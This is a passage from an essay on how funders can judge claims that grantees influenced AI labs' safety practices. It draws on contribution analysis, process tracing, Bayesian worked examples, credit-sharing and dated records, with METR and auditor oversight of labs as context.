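In a May review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development, but thought the company's report didn't establish this. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". An auditor may likewise believe that a grantee influenced a lab but think that the lab's statement doesn't prove it. A funder needs to hear both opinions.

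Since October, Anthropic has given six METR employees much wider access, including company hardware, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company lets outsiders examine it and publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic can no longer veto what the METR team publishes, but it can still require redactions in certain categories, and it makes the final decision on what falls into them.

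These six people may be better placed than any other outsiders to see where a test came from, but a funder can't just ask them. Enforceable contracts separate them from the rest of METR, and Anthropic has stressed that the arrangement isn't a way for other organisations to get its information. Anthropic would have to approve each question about influence. METR also does its own safety research, so it shouldn't be the one to certify a lab's use of that research.

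Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic to hold it to account. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works alongside some lab staff in Constellation, the shared office that Redwood once ran. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have a conflict of interest, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time.

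The objection is weaker for a claim of influence than for a claim that a model is safe, because the stakes are lower and Anthropic has little reason to drop an evaluator for reporting that a memo made no difference. But the ties are still a problem if the grantee works at Constellation too, because the evaluator may then be judging a friend.

### The auditors due by the end of the year

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, under an accord they signed with the White House in September. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) also reports January deadlines under the accord for control standards and board reviews. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* summarised the accord at the time as a four-point plan focused on independent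 audits and internal controls. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes it as nonbinding.

These audits, METR's reviews and the proposed assurance levels were not designed to certify who influenced a lab. An auditor who confirms that monitoring works has no reason to record who suggested it. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms, and an auditor could assess all of these well without learning any grantee's name.

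While the companies are hiring, a funder could still ask auditors who examine an important safety practice to note when it began and what the lab's records show about its origin. This would take little extra time, because the auditors will already have many of the records open. If a funder pays for a separate check of one claim, it should pay the same fee whatever the auditor finds, and agree beforehand that the auditor may report that the lab refused access.

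The auditor would be most reliable on dates and procedures. If the change log shows that the lab changed a test three weeks after a memo arrived, and an email mentions the memo, there is little doubt that the idea reached the lab and affected the test. It is harder to tell whether someone at the lab would have thought of it by the summer without the memo. Unless the files contain a plan or an old proposal, the auditor will have to guess, as anyone else would.

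## Combining the evidence on a single claim

A funder will rarely get an auditor into a lab. More often it has to draw a conclusion from a grantee's claim, an engineer's remark in an interview and a rumour from someone who knows the engineer. People who evaluate aid programmes and political campaigns have worked on the same problem for decades, because ministries also explain their decisions poorly. A funder can borrow contribution analysis from them to organise the inquiry, and process tracing to grade each piece of evidence.

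### Finding the weakest link

The evaluator John Mayne developed contribution analysis while working with Canada's auditor-general. *Contribution analysis* (Mayne, 2008) recommends the method where an experiment isn't practical. A funder can't experiment on a lab, because there is no identical lab that never received the memo.

BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis* sets out Mayne's six steps. An evaluator applying them to the memo on repeated test runs would start by stating the claim precisely and deciding how sure she needs to be. TASO's *Contribution analysis briefing* points out that the certainty needed depends on how people will use the answer. She would then draw the chain of events that must have happened if the claim is true: the grantee sent the memo, her friend read it, he told the engineer, the engineer tried repeated runs, and the team changed the test. Next she would gather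 the existing evidence for each link, write up the story so far and look for its weakest point. She would then collect new evidence on that point and revise the story, repeating the process if necessary.

The evidence for the memo's influence is weakest at the lunch. An email proves that the memo arrived and a change log proves that the test changed, but nobody wrote down the lunch conversation. The evaluator should therefore spend her time on the friend and the engineer rather than read the system card a third time.

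Mayne assumed that several causes usually work together in a "causal package". Evaluators can use his method to judge whether it is reasonable to conclude that the memo contributed, but BetterEvaluation warns against using it to calculate how much. They can also stop at the outset if the claimed contribution is implausibly large, as when a grantee claims that one blog post was responsible for a lab's rewrite of its whole safety framework.

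Evaluators used contribution analysis to find out whether two forestry research centres had improved forest management in six countries of the Congo Basin. They identified five ways the research could have had an effect, then drew on 65 interviews, 130 documents and three case studies. The centres had contributed most through national management standards and the criteria for certifying timber companies. An evaluator who only asked the companies which research they had read could easily have missed this. Similarly, an AI lab may adopt a grantee's idea because it appears in someone else's standard.

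A well-told story can persuade people without much evidence behind it. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice* reports that people now apply the method in such varied ways that it is uncertain which claims it supports. As a remedy, Mayne and the evaluation researcher Barbara Befani proposed combining it with process tracing in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* (2016). They used both methods to evaluate a teaching programme's effect on girls' school performance, and found the combination preferable to either alone.

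### Straws, hoops and smoking guns

Process tracing examines a single case step by step for evidence that one explanation predicts and its rivals don't. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, adapts four tests from earlier political scientists. The tests differ in whether a true claim must pass and whether passing is enough to confirm it.

A straw in the wind makes a claim only a little more or less plausible. If the grantee and the lab's test engineer attended the same workshop in January, they might have discussed repeated runs, but they might equally have discussed something else.

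A claim must pass a hoop test to remain possible. Here, the memo must have reached the lab before the lab changed its test. If the change log shows forty runs per scenario in January and the grantee wrote the memo in February, her claim is false. If the dates are in the right order, her claim is still possible, but so is every other explanation that fits them.

Smoking-gun evidence strongly confirms a claim, but its absence doesn't refute it. Anthropic mentioned using Docent, a tool built by Transluce, in the system card for Claude 4, which is about the strongest public evidence of use there can be. According to FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*, no flagship system card from Anthropic or OpenAI has mentioned Transluce's tools since. Transluce says Docent is widely used. The labs may have stopped using it or just stopped mentioning it, so the lack of mentions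 is only weak evidence against Transluce's claim.

A doubly decisive test can either confirm a claim or rule it out. If a lab required engineers to record the source of every change to a test, and an auditor confirmed that they did, an entry naming the memo would practically prove the claim, and an entry naming something else would practically disprove it. BetterEvaluation notes that evaluators rarely have such evidence. Collier says investigators can sometimes get the same effect by combining weaker tests. In his example, Sherlock Holmes clears two suspects in a racehorse trainer's death and concludes from several minor clues that the horse killed him.

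The table below compares the tests using invented probabilities. Each row starts from a 20% chance that the claim is true.

| Test | Chance of the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Estimate if the funder finds it | Estimate if the funder doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 27% | 14% |
| Hoop | 99% | 50% | 33% | 0.5% |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | 83% | 17% |
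| Doubly decisive | 99% | 1% | 96% | 0.3% |

The same evidence can belong in different rows depending on what the investigator knows. In Collier's example, the dead trainer was carrying a surgical knife. If such knives are extremely unusual, it is a smoking gun showing that he meant to hurt the horse, but if they are merely uncommon, it is a straw in the wind. Similarly, the lab's choice of 40 test runs matches the memo but proves little, because many engineers would pick a round number. If the memo had recommended 37 runs and the lab had used that number, the funder could be nearly certain that the memo had influenced the lab.

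In a 2019 addendum, Collier points to work that treats the tests as matters of degree, as a likelihood ratio does. He also stresses that rival explanations don't always exclude each other. For example, the lab's staff may have been complaining about inconsistent scores for months when the memo arrived, and the complaints and the memo could both have caused the change.

### Evaluations of closed-door influence

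In October 2014 the board of the Uganda Wildlife Authority voted to raise the amount local communities receive from each mountain-gorilla permit from $5 to $10. The Uganda Poverty and Conservation Learning Group, a network that had pushed for a larger share, appeared to have accelerated and shaped the decision. *Influencing policy change in Uganda*, from the environment and development research institute IIED, tested this claim by combining process tracing with explicit probabilities.

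Befani, who advised on the method, discusses the case in IIED's *Taking a more rigorous approach to evaluation* (2017). The network had an effect, but under unusually favourable conditions. One of its members also belonged to the authority, communities were putting particular pressure on the authority because the gorilla fee had just gone up, and the network's research had linked illegal activity in the park to anger about revenue sharing.

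The evaluators couldn't talk to some people who might have had stronger evidence, and their confidence in parts of the claim stayed fairly low. This lowered their confidence in the whole claim. For example, if a claim depends on four links and an evaluator is 90% sure of each, given the ones before it, she should be only about 66% sure of the whole claim (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If she is only 60% sure of one link, the total falls to about 44%.

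Befani and Stedman-Bryce (2017), in *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*, named this approach contribution tracing and illustrated it with a campaign for universal health care in Ghana. The largest application comes from 3ie, an organisation that supports evaluations of development programmes. Its staff reviewed more than 200 finished research projects between 2018 and 2020, as described in 3ie's *Using Contribution Analysis to Measure the Use of Evidence* (2024).

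For each claim that somebody had used the research, staff listed the evidence they would need. They then estimated the probability of finding each item if the claim was true, and the probability of finding it if something else had caused the change. They completed both steps before starting the search, which they limited to three months. A "jury" of trained colleagues reviewed each case. According to 3ie (2021), staff did not publish claims they couldn't verify.

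3ie rated 146 instances of use, from 81 projects. It was at least 85% confident in 84 of these and less than 80% confident in 18. These figures should encourage a funder, but with some reservations, because 3ie was checking research it had supported, its jurors were colleagues, and nobody seems to have tested whether claims rated at 85% are right 85% of the time. 3ie calls the rating objective, but people chose the probabilities that went into it.

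The practical lessons are more solid. Staff found instances of impact that the researchers had never reported because they hadn't thought of them that way. When the exercise ended, the projects behind the verified instances had been over for 4.5 years on average, and one interviewee compared the exercise to reopening cold cases. At an AI lab, the test might have been obsolete for years by then.

3ie also describes a case in which a citation was not enough to show influence. A 2015 Indian government report mentioned an evaluation of pollution regulation, but the changes didn't match what the evaluation had recommended. Officials sometimes cite a study to justify what they already wanted to do. 3ie accepted the claim only after finding that other decision-makers had cited the evaluation in their policies years later. An AI lab could similarly cite a respected nonprofit to support a rule it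 had already drafted.

### The memo claim from start to finish

In a new version of the memo example, the friend remembers to forward the memo. The grantee sent it on 2 February, and the lab moved to forty runs on 1 March. She tells her funder that the memo was a main reason for the change. The funder has heard many such claims, so it starts with a 20% probability that she is right, or odds of 0.25. Before questioning anyone, it writes down how likely each possible answer would be if she were right and if she were wrong.

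An interviewer who doesn't mention the grantee asks the test engineer where the forty runs came from, and he names her memo. An unprompted mention is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so the odds triple to 0.75.

The funder then asks an informant on another team, who tells the same story. She eats lunch with the engineer and probably heard it from him. If they were strangers, her report might also have a ratio of 3. But given what the engineer has said, the funder thinks she would agree with him 90% of the time if the claim were true and 75% of the time if it were false. Her report therefore has a ratio of only 1.2, which raises the odds to 0.9.

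Finally, the leader of the testing team signs a dated statement that names the memo and the changed procedure. Such a statement is five times as likely if the claim is true. The odds become 4.5, or about 82%:

0.25 × 3 × 1.2 × 5 = 4.5

If the funder forgets about the lunches and counts the informant as independent, it ends up at 92%.

| Evidence so far | Odds if the funder allows for the lunches | Odds if it treats the informant as independent |
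|---|---|---|
| Grantee's claim | 0.25 (20%) | 0.25 (20%) |
| Unprompted mention by the engineer | 0.75 (43%) | 0.75 (43%) |
| Informant's report | 0.9 (47%) | 2.25 (69%) |
| Signed statement | 4.5 (82%) | 11.25 (92%) |

The mistake is most harmful before the statement arrives, when the funder would think the claim is probably true based on what may be one man's story.

The team leader's statement needs the same scrutiny. If the leader asked the engineer what had happened and wrote down the answer, the funder has heard from the engineer three times. A ratio of 2 might then be fairer than 5, which would leave the estimate at 64%.

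When there is no statement, the estimate depends largely on why. If the funder never asked for one, the estimate stays at 47%. If the funder asked and was refused by a lab that considers each request, it falls to 33%. A refusal from a lab that probably turns everyone down lowers it only to 44%. When expected evidence is missing, *Qualitative Methods* advises evaluators to ask whether they had full access to the record and whether their sources were hiding something. Evaluators studying a frontier lab almost never have full access.

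The result also depends on the starting probability. With the same evidence, a funder that began at 10% would reach 67%, and one that began at 40% would reach 92%. Starting from the original 20%, more cautious ratios of 2, 1.1 and 3 would give 62%. The funder would do better to report "probably true, somewhere between 60% and 90%" than a single figure of 82%.

### Would the lab have done it six months later?

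3ie warns that readers can confuse its confidence ratings with the extent of the use. The 82% could be misread in the same way. It is the funder's confidence that the memo was a main reason for the change, not a measure of how much the memo achieved.

Suppose the lab will use the forty-run procedure for 24 months before replacing it. The team had a review of its tests planned for September that would have led to the same change, so the memo brought the change forward by only six months. Allowing for the 18% chance that the claim is wrong, the memo's expected credit is 4.9 months of better testing (6 × 0.82). A funder that ignored the review would credit the memo with 19.7 months (24 × 0.82).

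In practice nobody knows what the review would have found. The funder might think there is a 70% chance that it would have caught the problem, a 10% chance that the engineer would have noticed it himself within days of the memo's arrival, and a 20% chance that nobody would have noticed before the lab retired the test:

0.7 × 6 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × 24 = 9 months

Multiplying by 0.82 gives 7.4 months. More than half of this comes from the one-in-five chance that everybody would have missed the problem, so further questions about that chance are the most useful. The interviewer could ask what the last three reviews changed. If those reviews only corrected the wording of test scenarios, the September review would probably have missed the problem too, and the memo deserves much more credit.

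*Clearing the fog* (Befani, D'Errico and colleagues, 2016) argues that this kind of analysis can't capture the complexity of a policy change, and that evaluators should establish whether a clearly defined process took place. That is sound advice for an evaluator who only has to report what happened. A funder can't follow it fully, because it has to choose between grants, and a grant that led a lab to act a week sooner is less valuable than one that supplied an idea nobody else would have had.

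### One success and three funders

Suppose one foundation paid the grantee's salary, a second paid for the shared office where she met her friend, and a third paid for the course where she learned to design tests. If any one of them had not paid, the lab would have waited until September. Each foundation can truthfully tell its donors that its money gained six months of better testing, but adding the three claims together gives 18 months, when the lab gained only six.

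The opposite can also happen when two foundations split a salary that either would have paid in full. Neither made a difference by itself, because the other would have covered the cost, so each should claim no credit even though together they paid the whole salary.

One solution from game theory is the Shapley value, which averages what each funder adds across every possible order in which the funders could arrive. Three necessary foundations would get two months each, and two interchangeable ones would get three each, so the total is six in both cases. This is a reasonable rule for public claims. When a foundation decides whether to give again, it should still ask what would happen without its money, as long as nobody adds its answer to the other funders' answers.

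FutureSearch's forecasts for 18 AI safety proposals show how much other funders can matter. It estimated that Timaeus had a 46% chance of getting two unaffiliated organisations to use or extend its methods by the end of 2028 if a donor gave nothing, and a 49% chance if the donor gave the full $589,000 Timaeus was seeking. Timaeus has merged into Resolution, the large new organisation backed by Coefficient Giving, and FutureSearch reasoned that so much institutional money greatly reduces the effect of smaller grants.

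The question of who mattered most may have no right answer. Mayne (2019), in *Assessing the Relative Importance of Causal Factors*, expects that it usually can't have a numerical one. People who ask it may mean whose influence others noticed, what role each cause played, how much each funder spent or how large an obstacle each removed. The office might come first by spending, but the salary that allowed her to write the memo would come first by role.

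### Records made before anyone knows the result

The funder could have avoided much of this work if the grantee had sent it a copy of her memo in February. Unlike a memory, a dated copy can't have changed to fit what the lab did later.

If a researcher's memo is too sensitive to share, she can still prove that she had written it by a certain date. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters, and changing a single comma produces a different string. If she emails the string to her funder in February and reveals the memo in December, anyone can recompute the string and confirm that the text is the same. She should add random characters to a short memo before hashing it, because otherwise someone could guess its contents and check each guess against the string.

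A sealed log is better for advice given in conversation. After each exchange, the grantee records the date, the lab, her advice and what she expects the lab to do, and deposits the entry with a law firm or another third party. The funder doesn't see the log unless a claim comes up, and then the holder opens only the relevant entries. This would suit the grantee whose friend asked her not to name the lab. She should leave out anything the lab told her in confidence, because a court could order the holder to produce the log.

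These records prove that an idea existed on a given date, but not that the lab received it. A grantee can also game them by depositing many suggestions. If a grantee deposits 50 different suggestions in a year, each with a 5% chance that the lab will do the same thing unprompted, there is a 92% chance of at least one match even if the grantee influences nobody. The holder should therefore number the entries and tell the funder how many there are.

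Labs could deposit dated hashes of their own research plans, which would protect them from outsiders who claim credit for something they were already doing. An auditor could then compare the dates. In the memo example, suppose the lab had the idea before 2 February in half of the cases where the claim is false. If the auditor finds no sign of the idea in the lab's records from before then, the odds double from 4.5 to 9, and the estimate rises from 82% to 90%. If the auditor finds that the team had already decided in January to do forty runs, the claim is ruled out, regardless of what the team leader signed.

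### Objections to measuring influence at all

An engineer who talks freely at lunch may stop once he learns that a grantee logs the conversation afterwards. If enough people react like this, logging will end the conversations it was meant to study, and the labs will miss out on good advice. Nobody knows how strong this effect is.

A funder can limit the risk that lab staff will stop talking to grantees by asking grantees to record only their own advice, never who heard it, and by examining only a few claims. Oxfam GB evaluates a random sample of its mature projects each year and uses process tracing for the policy work, Hutchings and Bowman explain in *APC Week*. According to Oxfam, this programme produced 24 reviews on policy influence and related themes between 2011 and 2017. Sampling leaves most conversations unexamined, and selecting at random stops staff from picking their favourite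 successes. But if a lab's staff would stop talking to a grantee even under these rules, the funder should leave that relationship unexamined and accept not knowing whether the grantee's advice had any influence.

Measuring influence could also reward access over good research. 3ie's staff found that the use of research depended on relationships with decision-makers, researchers' networks and champions inside the organisation, as well as on the quality of the evidence. In the Indian state of Haryana, a research team had worked closely with the government on a teaching method, but the education department didn't use the project's materials directly after the method's main supporter moved away. An AI funder that scored that team by uptake in Haryana would have penalised the researchers for a staff transfer.

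Oxfam's *Process Tracing*, a draft protocol, ends with "contribution scores" for each outcome. A funder should not tie renewals to scores like these, or to signed letters, because grantees would adapt to them. The easiest way to get a lab to take advice is to recommend what it already plans to do. The funder can guard against this by having someone judge the research before learning whether any lab used it, and by giving little credit for changes that were about to happen anyway.

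FutureSearch chose documented uptake as its outcome and left out proposals that didn't suit it, after noting that the measure was a poor fit for community resources and awareness-raising projects. That is harmless in a forecasting exercise, but a funder that did the same every year would gradually stop funding such work.

The last objection is that checking a claim may take more effort or money than the decision justifies. Sometimes it clearly does. For example, the estimate for the memo claim was 47% before the signed statement. If the funder would renew the grant at any estimate above 25%, it will renew whether the lab signs (raising the estimate to 82%) or refuses (lowering it to 33%), so the statement has no value for this decision.

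Suppose a $100,000 renewal would be worth $40,000 more than the funder's next-best option if the claim is true, and $60,000 less if it is false. The funder should renew only if the probability that the claim is true is above 60%. At 47% it would decline, but a signed statement would raise the probability to 82%, and renewing would then be worth about $21,800 on average. The chance of getting the statement is 29%, so seeking it is worth 0.29 × $21,800, or about $6,300. If seeking it cost as much as a typical British impact case study, around £7,500, the funder shouldn't try. For a $1 million grant with the same proportions, seeking the statement would be worth $63,000, and the funder should ask.

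For small grants, the funder can accept a lower standard of proof. Itad's *Tools and Tips* (2021), which is about evaluating advocacy with limited time and money, aims for a plausible and credible account without trying to prove who caused a change. Asking the right engineer two open-ended questions may be enough.

When a claim is worth checking, the choice of evidence depends mainly on how the idea is supposed to have reached the lab. The evidence strengths below are rough judgements about a single claim.

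| Evidence | Channel it covers | Main error | Cost | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations and system cards | Published papers and named tests | Misses private advice and unpublished work | Hours for one claim, a week or two for a whole portfolio | Strong when a lab says it used the work; weak when a secretive lab is silent |
| Staff accounts of unpublished research | Internal work in general | Unrepresentative witnesses who give no numbers | A few days | Weak; makes hidden use plausible |
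| Career records | Know-how that people bring with them | Mistakes a hire for the adoption of an idea | A few weeks for several hundred people | Weak alone; moderate with dates and teams |
| Planned interviews | Advice, conversation and internal use | Politeness and poor memory | Several weeks, much of it spent on booking and transcripts | Moderate if the mention is unprompted |
| Informants | Current work, including abandoned trials | Friends repeating one story | Little money, but legal risk and danger to the informant's job | Moderate for one; little more for that person's friends |
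| Signed lab statements | Any route the lab can trace | Vague praise and selective requests | Scarce staff time at the lab | Strong if specific and dated |
| Auditors with access to lab files | Anything the lab wrote down | Misses conversations | High, and the lab must agree | Very strong on dates; weaker on what would have happened anyway |
| Records made in advance | Private memos and conversations | Prove that advice existed, not that it arrived | Minutes per entry | Strong for ruling claims out; weak alone for confirming them |
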